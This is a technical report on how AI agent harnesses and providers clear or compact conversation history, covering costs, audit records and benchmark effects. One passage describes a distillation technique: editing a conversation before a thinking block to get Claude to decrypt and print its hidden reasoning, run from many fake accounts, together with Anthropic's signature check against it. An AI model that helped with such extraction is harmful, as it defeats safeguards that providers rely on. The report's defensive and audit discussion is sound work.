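
| Models | Read price | Clearing eight results | The same, with a one-hour cache | Clearing only the oldest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most Claude models, such as Opus 5 | 0.1 | 7 requests | 11 | 136 |
| Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | 0.05 | 14 | 23 | 283 |
| Fable and Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 | 0.025 | 29 | 47 | 578 |

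On Opus 5.5, clearing the eight results costs about 14 cents extra once and then saves one cent per request. Because cached text is cheap to read, there is less financial reason to remove anything while the cache is in use. A developer using a very new model may have better reasons to clear old text, such as improving the answers or staying within the context window.

Claude Haiku 5.5 is an exception because its price depends on the length of the prompt. When a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, Anthropic charges five times as much for every token in it, including those read from the cache. In the example, a fully cached request of 103,750 tokens would cost about 0.52 cents. If Anthropic measures the length after clearing, the next request would cost about 0.40 cents, so clearing would save money immediately even though the server has to write 30,000 tokens to the cache again.

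The formula depends on the ratio of S to R, so removing a lot at once pays off sooner than removing a little at every step. Anthropic's `clear_at_least` setting enforces a minimum for R but doesn't account for S. According to OpenClaw's *Session pruning*, this harness for personal agents asks Anthropic's server to start clearing at 300,000 tokens and to remove at least 50,000 when the model has a million-token window. If the server removed only that minimum and 200,000 tokens remained after the first edit, the clearing would take 96 requests to pay off on Opus 5.5.

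*Micro-Compaction*, a chapter of an unofficial study of Claude Code's source code, describes a more favourable setting. An optional rule starts at 180,000 tokens and removes at least 140,000, leaving at most 40,000. The rule therefore recovers its cost within about three requests at standard prices and seven at Opus 5.5 prices.

The formula also assumes that the agent does the same work either way, which may not be true. A tutorial on indepth.dev tested a rule that cuts every tool result to its first 500 characters. The rule suits the cache because it shortens each result the same way every time and never changes text the model has already read. But on a small bug fix, the agent failed in all three runs and cost about six times as much as an agent with the full history. The rule hid the code the agent needed, and the agent's tools couldn't show the rest of a file. A version that kept the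 three newest results intact passed all three runs. Three runs of one task are too few to rank these methods, but they show how saving money on each request can make the whole session more expensive.

### Paying for a summary

Compaction leaves almost nothing after the edit except the summary and perhaps some recent messages, so S is small. Instead, the customer pays for a model to read the history and write the summary, and the price depends heavily on whether the model can read the history from the cache.

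Docker recommends a smaller, cheaper model for summaries, and pairs Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Haiku 4.5 in its example. By default, its agent compacts at 90% of the context window, or 180,000 tokens for Sonnet 4.5. If the history is still in the cache and the summary request starts with the same text, Sonnet can write a 3,500-token summary for about 11 cents. Haiku can't use Sonnet's cache, so it has to process the history from scratch, which costs about 20 cents. Once the cache has expired, Sonnet's cost rises to about 59 cents and Haiku becomes cheaper, so no fixed choice of summary model is cheaper in both cases.

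OpenAI acknowledges that compaction can reset the cache, but says a shorter prompt can still cost less even when a smaller share of it comes from the cache. It advises developers to compare total input cost before and after compaction.

### Removing text after the cache has expired

Once the cache has expired, the server has to write the whole prompt to the cache again, whether or not anything changes. Removing text then has no extra cost and immediately saves the price of writing R tokens. In the example, that saves 25 cents on Opus 5.5, compared with one cent per request while the cache is in use. The cheapest time to remove old text is therefore just after a long pause.

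A pause long enough for the cache to expire can also occur in the middle of a task. Anthropic counts the five-minute lifetime from the start of the last request that used the cache. If the model takes four minutes to answer, the next request has to start within about a minute, and a slow test run could take longer than that. A client can estimate the expiry with a clock, but the provider has more information, at least in principle. OpenAI, for example, keeps cached results on individual machines, and when traffic is heavy it may send a request to a machine that lacks them.

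When OpenClaw removes text itself, it waits until the cache's lifetime has passed since the start of the last successful request. It does nothing if the prompt fills less than about 30% of the context window. Otherwise, it shortens each tool result over 4,000 characters to its first and last 1,500 characters. If the prompt still fills about half the window and at least 50,000 characters of removable results remain, it replaces those results with placeholders. It always leaves the last three assistant turns unchanged. OpenClaw then records how it shortened each result and sends the same version on every later request, so the new prefix stays stable.

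Claude Code has a similar rule, according to *Micro-Compaction*. After a 60-minute gap, it can clear all but the five most recent results from tools such as file reading and search. A comment in the code explains that the cache has expired for every user by then, so "we never force a miss that wouldn't have happened". The rule was off by default in the version the chapter covers, and Anthropic could turn it on remotely.

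The chapter describes a method for active sessions that avoids rewriting the cache. Claude Code sends the server an instruction called `cache_edits`, which deletes particular tool results from the stored prefix and leaves the rest usable. Only the provider can offer this, because only the provider can change the stored prefix. Anthropic's public clearing rule doesn't work this way, so each clearing causes a new cache write.

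The chapter doesn't explain what happens inside the model after such a deletion. The model calculated its stored results for later tokens while the deleted text was still in the prompt. If the server keeps those results unchanged, they still reflect that text, so a deleted file could continue to influence the model.

Removal after a pause can also go wrong. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change made on March 26, 2026, to clear old reasoning when a user returned to a Claude Code session after more than an hour. The cache would have expired anyway, so a shorter prompt would make the session cheaper to resume. Claude Code should have cleared the reasoning once and then gone back to sending all of it. Because of a bug, it set every later API request to keep only the most recent reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, that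 message counted as a new turn, and the model lost the reasoning behind the step it was working on.

Users complained that Claude had become forgetful and repetitive and chose odd tools. The change was intended to save money, but the repeated clearing also made requests miss the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause and fixed it on April 10. The API had followed Claude Code's instructions correctly, so moving the deletion to a server doesn't protect a session from a mistake in the harness.

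### The check on earlier reasoning

On Anthropic's newest models, a signature check is a stronger reason than price to run removal on the provider's server. Each encrypted thinking block that a client sends back has a signature, which the server uses to check that the preceding conversation hasn't changed since the model produced the block. Anthropic calls this preserved thinking. Price is a weaker reason because a harness that tracks time can also make rare, large cuts.

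Anthropic's server checks whether the system prompt, the set of tools or any message before a thinking block has changed. If so, it rejects the request with an error by default. A client can instead ask the server to drop the affected block and every later thinking block. The request then succeeds, and the response lists the dropped blocks.

The purpose is to stop unauthorized distillation, which is training a model on the output of a more advanced one. Although the reasoning is encrypted to keep it hidden, Anthropic says a user could get Claude to decrypt and print it by editing the conversation before a thinking block. The company describes this as a common technique in large campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts. It gives no figures for how often this happened or how much the check has reduced it.

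The check applies to all API accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies by default only to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most distillation there. The same cutoff date applies to customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A harness that edits its history can therefore work for one developer on Opus 5.5 and fail for another who signed up later.

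On Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, Anthropic also lets the model read a thinking block only when the account that created it, or a linked account, sends it. If another account sends the block, the server drops it and processes the rest of the request. This makes stolen transcripts less useful and protects private information in shared ones. But if a colleague resumes a session from an unlinked account, the model won't receive the same input, even if the transcript is complete.

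### Which edits fail?

The cache and the check both require a stable prefix, but they treat some changes differently:

| Change | Can the server reuse the cache after the change? | Do later thinking blocks stay valid? |
|---|---|---|
| The client adds a message at the end | Yes | Yes |
| The client rewrites the system prompt | No | No |
| The client shortens or deletes an old tool result | No | No |
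| The client removes every thinking block before some point | No | Yes |
| The client removes one thinking block from the middle | No | No |
| The server clears old tool results | No | Yes |
| The server compacts the conversation | No | Yes |

Clearing on the server passes the check because the check compares what the client sends, which is still the full history, rather than the server's edited copy. After server-side compaction, the check covers only what comes after the latest compaction block. Anthropic's documented features therefore have an advantage over the client's edits in that the model keeps its reasoning, but they have no advantage for the cache.

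Suppose a client on Fable 5.2 deletes the oldest of the example's eleven tool results from its own history. By default, the next request fails. If the client has asked the server to drop invalid blocks, the request succeeds, but the model loses nearly all its reasoning from the session, because that reasoning came after the deleted result. If the server clears the same result instead, the model keeps all its reasoning. Anthropic warns that dropping blocks can greatly increase the number of output tokens, and recommends it only as a stopgap.

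Changes made for reasons other than saving space can also fail. A harness invalidates all the reasoning in the conversation if it puts the current time in its system prompt or adds an ordinary tool partway through. If a message links to an image, the server compares the image itself, so a link to the latest screenshot fails as soon as the screenshot changes.

Anthropic says harnesses most commonly edit the conversation history by adding a reminder after each batch of tool results and deleting it on the next request. As a replacement, it offers a system message with the setting `clear_at`. The model reads the message on the current turn, and the server removes it from the prompt after the next user message, which can be a batch of tool results. The cleared message uses no tokens, but the client has to keep it in its history. Someone who reads the transcript later could therefore find ten copies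 of a reminder, although the model never had more than one in its prompt at a time.

OpenAI similarly advises developers to preserve the cache by appending new messages instead of rewriting earlier ones, keeping tool definitions stable, and putting changing details such as timestamps near the end. To change how much the model reasons, a client can append a settings entry instead of altering the original setting. A history managed this way only grows, so developers who don't want to rewrite it themselves have to leave any shortening to the server.

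### What can a client still remove?

A client can still replace the whole history with its own summary. Anthropic claims this method works about as well as more elaborate ones for most workloads. The new request passes the check on every model because it contains no old thinking blocks.

If the claim is right, developers who compact in their own code lose little performance, and they can keep both the summary and the exact request. Anthropic gave no figures, but its endorsement of developers doing it themselves is some evidence for the claim, because it has a reason to promote its own compaction feature.

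When a client replaces old messages with its own summary and keeps recent turns word for word, it loses the reasoning in those turns, because the model produced that reasoning while the old messages were still there. A client that writes its summary in the background has the same problem, because the agent takes more steps before the summary is ready, and the reasoning from those steps depends on the old history.

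The check lets a client replace the whole history, but the client can't itself cut a few turns from the middle and keep the later reasoning. It has to give up that reasoning or use Anthropic's server-side clearing, which is where Anthropic directs developers. Anthropic also advises against compacting while a tool call is waiting for its result, because the model needs its reasoning to finish that step.

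### Where does removal run by default?

Anthropic's and OpenAI's APIs compact a conversation only when the client requests it. The harness usually controls this setting, and many users never see it.

Harnesses differ in where they run compaction. Docker's agent summarises on the client unless the user turns this off. Nous Research's *Context Compression and Caching* describes the defaults of Hermes Agent, which compresses the history once it fills half the context window. When a session runs through OpenAI's Codex, Hermes by default leaves compaction to Codex, which calls OpenAI's endpoint. Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for testing models, has a "native" option that hands compaction to the provider and works with OpenAI's Responses API and Claude 4.6. An evaluator who chooses this option tests the provider's compaction together with the model.

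OpenClaw's default removal method depends on how the user logs in. With an Anthropic API key and a direct connection, OpenClaw has Anthropic's server clear old results based on size, however long it has been since the last request. With a Claude subscription login, OpenClaw trims results itself, by default only after an hour's pause. Two people running the same task on the same model could therefore send it different text. Local trimming also rewrites old messages, so on a model with Anthropic's check, it should invalidate the later reasoning unless OpenClaw handles the reasoning blocks separately. OpenClaw's description of this feature doesn't mention the check.

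In February 2026, OpenClaw began turning on OpenAI's server-side compaction automatically for compatible OpenAI models. OpenClaw's *Context Window & Compaction* (2026) explains that this is separate from OpenClaw's own compaction, which is also on by default, and that the two can run together. OpenClaw writes a summary to its session file, while OpenAI compacts the history on its server. A developer who finds only the local summary could easily assume that no other compaction had taken place.

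Proxies such as LiteLLM, also called gateways, add another place where removal can happen. LiteLLM accepts Anthropic's setting for threshold compaction whichever provider the request goes to, but the result varies:

| Where LiteLLM sends the request | What happens to Anthropic's compaction setting |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's API, or Claude on Google's cloud | The provider compacts |
| OpenAI's Responses API | LiteLLM translates the setting into `compact_threshold`, and OpenAI compacts |
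| xAI or Gemini | LiteLLM writes the summary with a model that the operator has chosen |
| DeepSeek, through its own version of Anthropic's interface | LiteLLM passes the setting on unchecked, and DeepSeek decides what to do with it |
| Claude on Microsoft's Azure AI | The server rejects the request, because LiteLLM leaves out a required header |

LiteLLM's translation for OpenAI carries over only the token threshold, so a developer's custom instructions, such as a request to preserve the user's restrictions, never reach OpenAI. If the developer didn't set a threshold, OpenAI applies its own default instead of Anthropic's 150,000 tokens. With xAI or Gemini, the operator first has to choose a summary model. Otherwise, LiteLLM forwards the full conversation and reports an error in the response, and a developer who doesn't check for the error may believe that compaction is working.

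OpenRouter, another gateway, passes the error back to the client when a history fails Anthropic's check, rather than repairing the history. It is then up to the client to ask for the invalid reasoning to be dropped. OpenRouter warns in its guide to Fable 5.1 that some providers already reject edited histories and the others could start at any time. A harness that rewrites old messages may therefore work through one provider and fail when OpenRouter sends the same session to another.

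## What can a client see of a removal, and what record would fill the gaps?

When a provider edits a prompt on its own servers, the client can learn about the edit only from the response. Some responses include a readable summary of the edit, some give only a count, and some don't mention it. A client that has kept its transcript and settings can often work out much of what is missing.

### Which tool results did the server clear?

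After clearing, Anthropic's API adds a field called `applied_edits` to the response, with an entry for each rule it applied. The entry for tool results counts the results cleared and the tokens removed. The entry for reasoning counts the turns cleared and the tokens removed, which are three and 15,000 in Anthropic's sample. Neither entry identifies the removed items or includes their text.

The server clears the oldest tool results first, so the client can usually work out which ones were cleared. It can start from the oldest result in its transcript, skip any from excluded tools, and count off the reported number. In the earlier example, with eleven results of 6,250 tokens each, a report of eight cleared results means the first eight were cleared.

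This works only if the client knows which settings it sent:

| Settings | What `applied_edits` reports | Results the model could not read |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults | 8 results, 50,000 tokens | 1 to 8 |
| `keep` set to 5 | 6 results, 37,500 tokens | 1 to 6 |
| Results 1 and 2 come from an excluded tool | 6 results, 37,500 tokens | 3 to 8 |

The last two reports are identical, although the model could read the first two results in only one of the cases. An evaluator who has the response but not the settings can't tell the two cases apart. If the results had different lengths, the evaluator might be able to tell from the token totals.

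Anthropic doesn't specify whether the trigger on later requests is checked against the full history or the shortened prompt, but the report could also show which. Suppose the agent gets a twelfth result of the same size, which brings the full history to about 110,000 tokens. The server would clear nine results and leave 53,750 tokens if it measures the full history, or clear the same eight and leave 60,000 if it measures the shortened prompt. The prompt length in the response's token usage should provide a second check, in case `applied_edits` counts only newly cleared results.

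Anthropic also has a token-counting endpoint that shows a prompt's length before and after clearing. In its sample, clearing would shorten a prompt from 70,000 tokens to 25,000. An auditor could send logged requests to this endpoint months later, but the counts would reflect how the server edits prompts at that time, which may differ from how it edited them during the run.

Even a client with an exact list of the missing results can't reconstruct the rendered input, because Anthropic doesn't publish the placeholder's wording and the server may also have added a warning that clearing was about to start.

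A client can also miss the `applied_edits` report if it stops reading a streamed response early, perhaps because the user has cancelled. The API sends the report in the last message event.

### Comparing a summary with the transcript

Anthropic's compaction returns a readable summary, so anyone with the transcript can check what the summary left out. In the example session where the user forbade deletions, an auditor could list every instruction still in force and look for each one in the summary. With threshold compaction, the compaction block's position in the history shows which messages it replaced. With on-demand compaction, the client's compaction request contains the replaced messages.

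A long session may have several summaries, and the auditor should compare each one with the context the model had when writing it. With threshold compaction, the model writes the second summary from the first summary and the turns since then. If the first summary left out the ban on deletion and nobody repeated the ban, the model can't restore it in the second. An auditor who compared only the last summary with the full transcript would find that the ban was missing but might blame the wrong compaction.

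The auditor also needs to know that the summary in the log is the one the model read. The API rejects altered blocks from on-demand compaction, so an auditor could send a logged block back and see whether the API accepts it. AWS's sample block for threshold compaction has no signature, so edits to that summary may be impossible to detect.

### Testing an encrypted compaction item

The client can tell from an encrypted item that compaction happened, and from the item's position when it happened. OpenAI calls the item opaque, and the client can read only its ID. A developer therefore can't compare its contents with the transcript or find out whether an omission came from the compaction or from the model's later reasoning. The user messages that the compact endpoint retains are a partial exception, because the client can still read them.

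An auditor can still test an encrypted item by asking the model about it. The item works in any compatible request, so the auditor can put a copy in a separate request and add a question, without affecting the original session. OpenAI's sample code similarly compacts a conversation about a trip to Kyoto and then asks, "Which city is my trip to?"

In the example session, an auditor could ask the model which limits the user had set. If the model mentions the ban on deletion, and nothing else in the request does, the item almost certainly preserved the ban. If the model doesn't mention it, the item may have lost it or the answer may be incomplete, so the auditor should ask several times in different ways. Even a correct answer doesn't show that the agent would have recalled the ban while working on the task, because the question directs the model's attention to it.

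### Reasoning that disappears without an error

Anthropic's API doesn't report some removals by default. When it drops thinking blocks because a session has moved to an incompatible model, the client gets a list of them only if its request includes the beta header `thinking-binding-controls-2026-08-01`. The response's `input_transformations` field then gives the position of each dropped block and the reason it was dropped. This is more precise than `applied_edits`, which gives only totals.

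Batch jobs can lose reasoning in another way. An edited history normally causes an error, but Anthropic's Message Batches API, which processes many requests together, drops the invalid blocks by default and continues. A team that runs its evaluations in batches could therefore get a complete set of answers, some of them produced without the model's earlier reasoning. The client can prevent this by explicitly asking for errors.

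The API also returns no error when it drops thinking blocks from an unlinked account, according to Anthropic. The developer may notice only that the next response is slower and uses more tokens. It isn't clear whether `input_transformations` covers this case, because the migration guide gives only two reasons for a dropped block, a changed history and an incompatible model.

For a complete record, a client that streams its responses has to save both the first event, which contains `input_transformations`, and the last event, which contains `applied_edits`.

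### What token counts reveal

A sudden drop in prompt length is often a sign of compaction, but a developer has to know which count to use. With Anthropic's threshold compaction, the headline totals omit the summarising step, which appears only in a separate list, `usage.iterations`. In AWS's sample, the headline input is 45,000 tokens.

That number contradicts AWS's explanation that the headline figure is the sum of every step except compaction. That sum would be 23,000. The sample may contain an error, but a developer who wants the length of the rendered input should use the last entry in the list, because AWS describes it as the effective context size after compaction.

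With on-demand compaction, the headline counts are zero even though the model reads the whole conversation, so a log that stores only those counts would make the request look free. On later requests, the API leaves out the list unless it compacts again, so the compaction block in the history is the only sign that the model is working from a summary.

A developer can conclude little from token counts alone, as a case on OpenAI's developer forum shows. In April 2026, matias_torem described a shop's chatbot whose history was held on OpenAI's servers, in the thread *Compact a Response with Conversations API*. The developer had set compaction to start at 10,000 tokens, and the API returned compaction items. But the input grew from 6,993 to 19,260 tokens over eight requests and never fell after passing the threshold. The developer concluded that the server wasn't using the compacted history.

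OpenAI's support account agreed that this was a possible explanation. Another forum member suggested that compaction was working but had little to remove, because it doesn't shorten user messages. If so, compaction on OpenAI's server would treat user messages much as the compact endpoint does, but OpenAI's guide doesn't specify whether it does. The developer accepted this explanation, but it may be incomplete, because the chatbot also ran catalogue searches that could return many items, and compaction should have been able to shorten those results. The developer couldn't check either explanation directly, because the compaction item was encrypted and the history was on OpenAI's servers.

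### Is the removed text really lost?

When a provider removes text on its servers, the client usually still has that text. Anthropic's clearing and threshold compaction leave the client's history complete. Even when OpenAI holds the conversation, the harness has sent each user message, run most of the tools and received each answer, so it could have saved them all. Encrypted reasoning is an exception, because the client never had a readable copy.

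The client doesn't have the rendered input, so an evaluator who finds the ban on deletion at the top of the file has no obvious reason to suspect that the model couldn't read it.

The text disappears only if the client discards it or never saves it, but the providers' examples encourage clients to discard it. OpenAI suggests dropping everything before the latest compaction item to reduce delays. Anthropic's sample code for pausing after compaction replaces the program's list of messages with the compaction block and the last three messages. Anthropic also describes a helper in its client library that replaces the conversation history with the compaction block alone after an on-demand compaction.

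These are sensible ways to prepare the next request, but they cause a problem when a developer also uses the same list as the permanent record. A harness can avoid this by writing each message to a separate log before it shortens the list.

A harness can also do the compaction itself, so the request it sends already contains the shortened history. The evaluation framework Inspect can do this with its edit and trim methods. The provider may still add text or change the format, but the evaluator knows what the harness removed.

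### Why do providers encrypt and delete?

Anthropic encrypts reasoning mainly to prevent distillation, which could give another model Claude's abilities without its safeguards against misuse. It also wants to hide private information in the reasoning from anyone who reads a leaked transcript.

In its guide, OpenAI doesn't explain why it encrypts compaction items. They contain reasoning as well as task state, so the motive may be similar. Encryption also lets the client store the items between requests without being able to read them, so OpenAI doesn't have to keep a copy.

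That matters to customers who want zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store their data after it has answered. Companies often want this for sensitive information. Anthropic's threshold compaction is compatible with zero data retention, and so is OpenAI's server-side compaction if the client sets `store` to false.

Encryption and zero retention both make an audit harder. If an outside auditor resends the last request of a failed run on Claude Fable 5.2 from an unlinked account, the model answers without its earlier reasoning, so it might avoid the mistake or make a different one. The auditor would have to use the company's account or a linked one, such as another account in the same parent organisation.

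Under zero retention, the provider also has no copy to consult if the client's log is incomplete. But Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models from version 5 onwards require 30 days of retention unless Anthropic expressly authorises an exception, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. Anthropic automatically deletes prompts and completions after at least 30 days, unless a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. The policy also covers Anthropic's models on other companies' cloud platforms. On Amazon's platform, a customer can look up a model's retention mode through the API, and in AWS's example, Fable 5 allows only a mode that shares data with the provider.

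*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that Anthropic was backing away from its data retention requirement after companies objected that they couldn't easily use the models with sensitive information. A replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is eventually supposed to offer the privacy of zero retention.

Retention would help an auditor only if Anthropic stored the edited prompt and agreed to share it. A promise to keep prompts could mean keeping only the request as the client sent it, which a careful client already has. Many problems also come to light more than 30 days after a run. Most developers can therefore depend only on the records they keep themselves.

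### A minimal record

A useful record for each request would have seven parts:

| Part | What it helps to establish | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|
| The request as sent | What the client gave the provider | Yes, if the client logs it |
| Settings and beta headers | Which rules applied, and which reports the client asked for | Yes, if the client logs them |
| Reported edits | How much the server removed | Partly, as counts of cleared items and optional lists of dropped reasoning |
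| The compaction item | What replaced the earlier turns | Yes, but only Anthropic's is readable |
| The time | Which version of the provider's rules was in force | Yes, from the client's clock |
| The model version | Which defaults applied | Yes, by name, though the server's software can change under the same name |
| A hash of the rendered input | Whether a reconstruction matches what the model read | Apparently not from Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI |

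The log should contain an exact copy of the request. Anthropic recommends capturing request bodies to check whether a harness changes its history, and warns against passing stored responses through code that drops unfamiliar or empty fields. Both precautions also suit an audit log. If a message links to an image, the log should also include the image or a hash of it.

Saving every request in full would take a lot of space. If the harness only adds to its history, as Anthropic's check on earlier reasoning encourages, it can instead save just the new items and a hash of the whole request.

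The settings are short, but they can matter more than the messages. During the Claude Code fault of March 2026, someone reading the settings could have seen the wrong instruction in the first affected session, while the conversation would have shown only that the model had lost earlier context.

The time is important because providers change their rules, or at least their descriptions of them, as OpenAI did with its "auto" truncation.

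The last part needs the provider's help. The provider could calculate a hash of the exact tokens the model read and return it with the response. A hash is a short code calculated from data. Changing the data changes the code, and the only way to recover the data from the code is to guess the data and check the guess. The hash would add only 64 characters and wouldn't reveal hidden instructions or encrypted reasoning.

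A hash would be most useful for comparing runs. An evaluator who repeated a request could compare the hashes to check whether the model had read the same input both times. A difference would reveal dropped reasoning or a changed clearing rule, even if neither appeared in the response.

Reconstructing the input would be harder. A client could produce two versions of a prompt, one with eight results cleared and one with nine, and see which matched the hash. But neither would match if the client had one character of the placeholder wrong or didn't know how the provider arranges the prompt. The provider would have to publish those details or offer a service that checks a proposed reconstruction.

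### Reporting compaction to the user's interface

A standard event could make part of this record available to more programs. The Agent Client Protocol is an open standard for connecting coding agents to editors and other interfaces. In the protocol, "agent" means what is usually called the harness, and "client" means the program the user sees. Agents can use the protocol to report how full the context window is, but it has no event for compaction. They therefore leave compaction unreported, report it in a format of their own, or announce it in an ordinary message, which then becomes part of the conversation.

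*Session Compaction*, a July 2026 draft by benbrandt, would add a dedicated event for compaction. Each event would have an ID and a status of in progress, completed, failed or cancelled. Its fixed place in the session's timeline would let a user who reconnects later see where the compaction happened. The agent could add a readable summary, or an error message if the compaction failed.

The summary is optional because some harnesses get readable text, while others get only an encrypted result or a signal that compaction has finished. benbrandt also advises agents to leave out the summary if it could reveal context the user couldn't otherwise see, such as a developer's hidden instructions. With OpenAI's encrypted items, the user might therefore learn only that compaction happened and when.

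Even a full summary might not include everything the model received. benbrandt explains that the replacement history can also include developer instructions, retained user messages and encrypted data, and that the event shows only the part suitable for display. An evaluator who treated the displayed summary as complete could wrongly conclude that a retained message had been lost.

The event would make users much more likely to be told when compaction happens. It would help auditors less, since it has no standard field for the token counts, the model that wrote the summary or a hash of the new prompt. An agent could put these in the event's extension field, but other programs would have no standard way to find them. The draft also doesn't cover clearing. And if a proxy such as LiteLLM hides a provider's compaction from the harness, the harness can't report it.

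### Signing what the provider executed

Another weakness of a client's log is that the client could have changed it, so an outside evaluator might want evidence from the provider that a particular request led to a particular response. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a way to add such evidence to existing APIs. The proposal responds to an audit of 17 unofficial services that claimed to be compatible with official model APIs but whose performance differed from the official versions by as much as 47%. Guan lists context truncation among the undeclared changes that can alter a model's behaviour.

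With AEX, the client asks for a signed statement when it sends its request. The service converts the request to a standard format, so that differences in spacing or field order don't change the result, and calculates a hash. It does the same for the response, signs both hashes and returns them with the response. The client recalculates the hashes from its own copies and checks the signature with the service's public key. If the client marks the statement as required, a service that can't provide it should return an error.

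An optional second hash is the part most relevant to removal. It covers the request that the service executed, after any changes the service is willing to explain. Suppose a client sends eleven tool results and the server clears eight. The first hash would match the client's full request, and the second would match the shortened one. If the two hashes differed, the client would know that the service had changed the request, even without any other report.

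A gateway that rewrites a request could also sign a receipt with the hash before the change, the hash after it and the name of the policy it applied. If a proxy cleared old results and the provider then compacted the conversation, the receipts could show which of them made each change. An evaluator would still need the intermediate requests to see what was removed, because the receipts don't include the text itself.

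The second hash would fill most of the last row of the minimal record, but it covers a request in JSON, the API's structured text format, rather than the rendered input, which is the tokens the model reads. A provider can leave hidden instructions out of that request, and Guan states that AEX can't prove there were none. It also can't prove which model weights produced the answer. Because the second hash is optional, its absence doesn't show that the service left the request unchanged.

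AEX lets a client limit the first hash to certain fields, which is useful if a gateway adds harmless tracking information. An auditor would need those fields to include the messages, the tools and the clearing settings. Beta headers on Anthropic's API are outside the JSON request, so AEX wouldn't cover them, and the client would have to log them separately.

If a request is short or predictable, someone who sees its hash could guess the request and check the guess. To prevent this, Guan recommends adding a random value to each request before hashing it. But two identical requests then have different hashes, so an evaluator who wants to compare a repeated run with the original has to save the random value and reuse it.

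AEX is still a design with a working prototype. The prototype passed all 60 of its automated tests, and in 100 timed runs on one computer, checking a response typically took between 0.5 and 1.5 milliseconds. This suggests that hashing would not be an obstacle, but the service behind the prototype was a simulator that gave fixed answers, not a language model. The scheme also depends on whoever signs the statement being honest. If a provider cleared eight results but signed a hash of the full request, as though it had executed that request, the signature would still be valid.

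## Do agents still finish their tasks after compaction?

A complete log can show what compaction removed, but not whether the agent needed it. Researchers test this by running agents with different kinds of compaction and comparing how well they do their tasks. The first results seem to conflict. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found that two strong models scored about the same whether they compacted early or late. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used tasks that an agent had solved in all three of its runs. After its history was compacted partway through, the agent finished only 56.7% of these tasks on average.

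Both results can be right. The agents that Salle and colleagues tested kept most of their progress in files and had hours to recover anything they lost. In CompAct-Bench, many tasks left nothing on disk, and the agent could take only a limited number of further steps.

### Compacting early and late

Salle and colleagues ran their agents in OpenCode, an open-source coding harness, on three sets of long tasks. In PaperBench, the agent has to reproduce a machine-learning paper in code. In ProgramBench, it has to rebuild a command-line program that it can run but whose source code it can't read. In PostTrainBench, it has ten hours and one graphics processor to improve a small language model. Whenever the history reached a set length, the model summarised its work, and OpenCode started a fresh context with only the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.

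The thresholds ranged from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. A lower threshold means more compactions, and each one is another chance to lose something:

| Model | Context window | Compactions per run at 160,000 tokens | At 380,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 4.9 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.05 million | 15.1 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 400,000 | 27.7 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1 million | 1.0 | 0.4 |

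Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same at every threshold. GPT-5.4's scores are the stronger evidence that compacting more often made little difference, because it compacted fifteen times per run at the lowest threshold and only twice at the highest. GPT-5.3-Codex, the oldest of the four models, scored lower on PaperBench when it compacted early, with 0.38 at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 from 260,000 upwards, though its ProgramBench score stayed roughly level. Gemini compacted too rarely for its steady scores to be much evidence, and the PostTrainBench results varied too much between runs to support a conclusion.

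The study used only three of PaperBench's twenty papers and two programs from ProgramBench, with two runs per task at each setting. Each PaperBench score is therefore based on about six runs, so a loss of a few points could easily go unnoticed. The scores also exclude runs that didn't end in a valid submission, and failures were common on the other two benchmarks.

### Do other methods work better than a summary?

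At the 160,000-token threshold, Salle and colleagues also compared the default summary with four alternatives. None clearly beat it on any of the three benchmarks, and some did worse on PaperBench:

| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model summarises its own work (default) | Baseline | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| The harness also clears old tool results along the way | Similar | Similar | Similar |
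| The harness also saves the full history to a file | Similar | Similar | 0.24 |
| The harness removes old reasoning before the summary | Similar | 0.43 | Similar |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the summary | Similar | 0.43 | 0.18 |

Saving the full history didn't help, even though the summary gave the file's location and the agent could in principle have recovered everything. One likely reason is that an agent has to notice a gap before it looks for the missing information. The *Slipstream* agent whose summary left out Tom, for example, would have had no reason to open a saved history.

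GPT-5.4 did worse without its old reasoning, which is some evidence that performance can suffer when thinking blocks are dropped, for example because a client's edit failed Anthropic's check. But the only Claude model in the comparison wasn't affected.

Haiku's summaries worked for Claude Opus 4.6 but lowered the scores of both OpenAI models by 16 to 20 points, so Docker's advice to use a smaller, cheaper model for summaries may not suit every agent. Salle and colleagues suggest that models from the same provider may work better together. If so, Docker's example, which pairs Haiku with Claude Sonnet, is safer than pairing Haiku with a GPT model.

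### Progress in files and progress in the conversation

Salle and colleagues think early compaction did so little harm because agents can easily recover from it in current benchmarks. The goal is fixed from the start, and the agent's work accumulates on disk, so after a compaction the agent can reopen its files and see how far it had got.

CompAct-Bench tests this idea more directly. It has 79 web-search questions from BrowseComp, 96 software repairs from SWE-bench, and 25 workspace tasks, in which the agent works with files and other tools, from an internal test set. For each task, Chen and colleagues took one successful run and cut it 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through. The model under test then shortened everything before the cut to about a tenth of its length.

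Another agent then continued the task from the cut. It received the original instructions and the shortened history, and any files were as the first run had left them at that point. Claude Opus 4.8 always continued the search and repair tasks, and GPT-5.5 Codex always continued the workspace tasks, regardless of which model had written the summary. The agent could take only as many further steps as the successful run had needed after the cut.

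To see how much the agent could recover without a summary, Chen and colleagues also ran the searches and repairs with only the original instructions. The table gives the share of tasks the agent finished, and the rows with a summary average all twelve models tested:

| What the agent started from | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs: original files, no summary | 48.5% | 35.5% | 15.6% |
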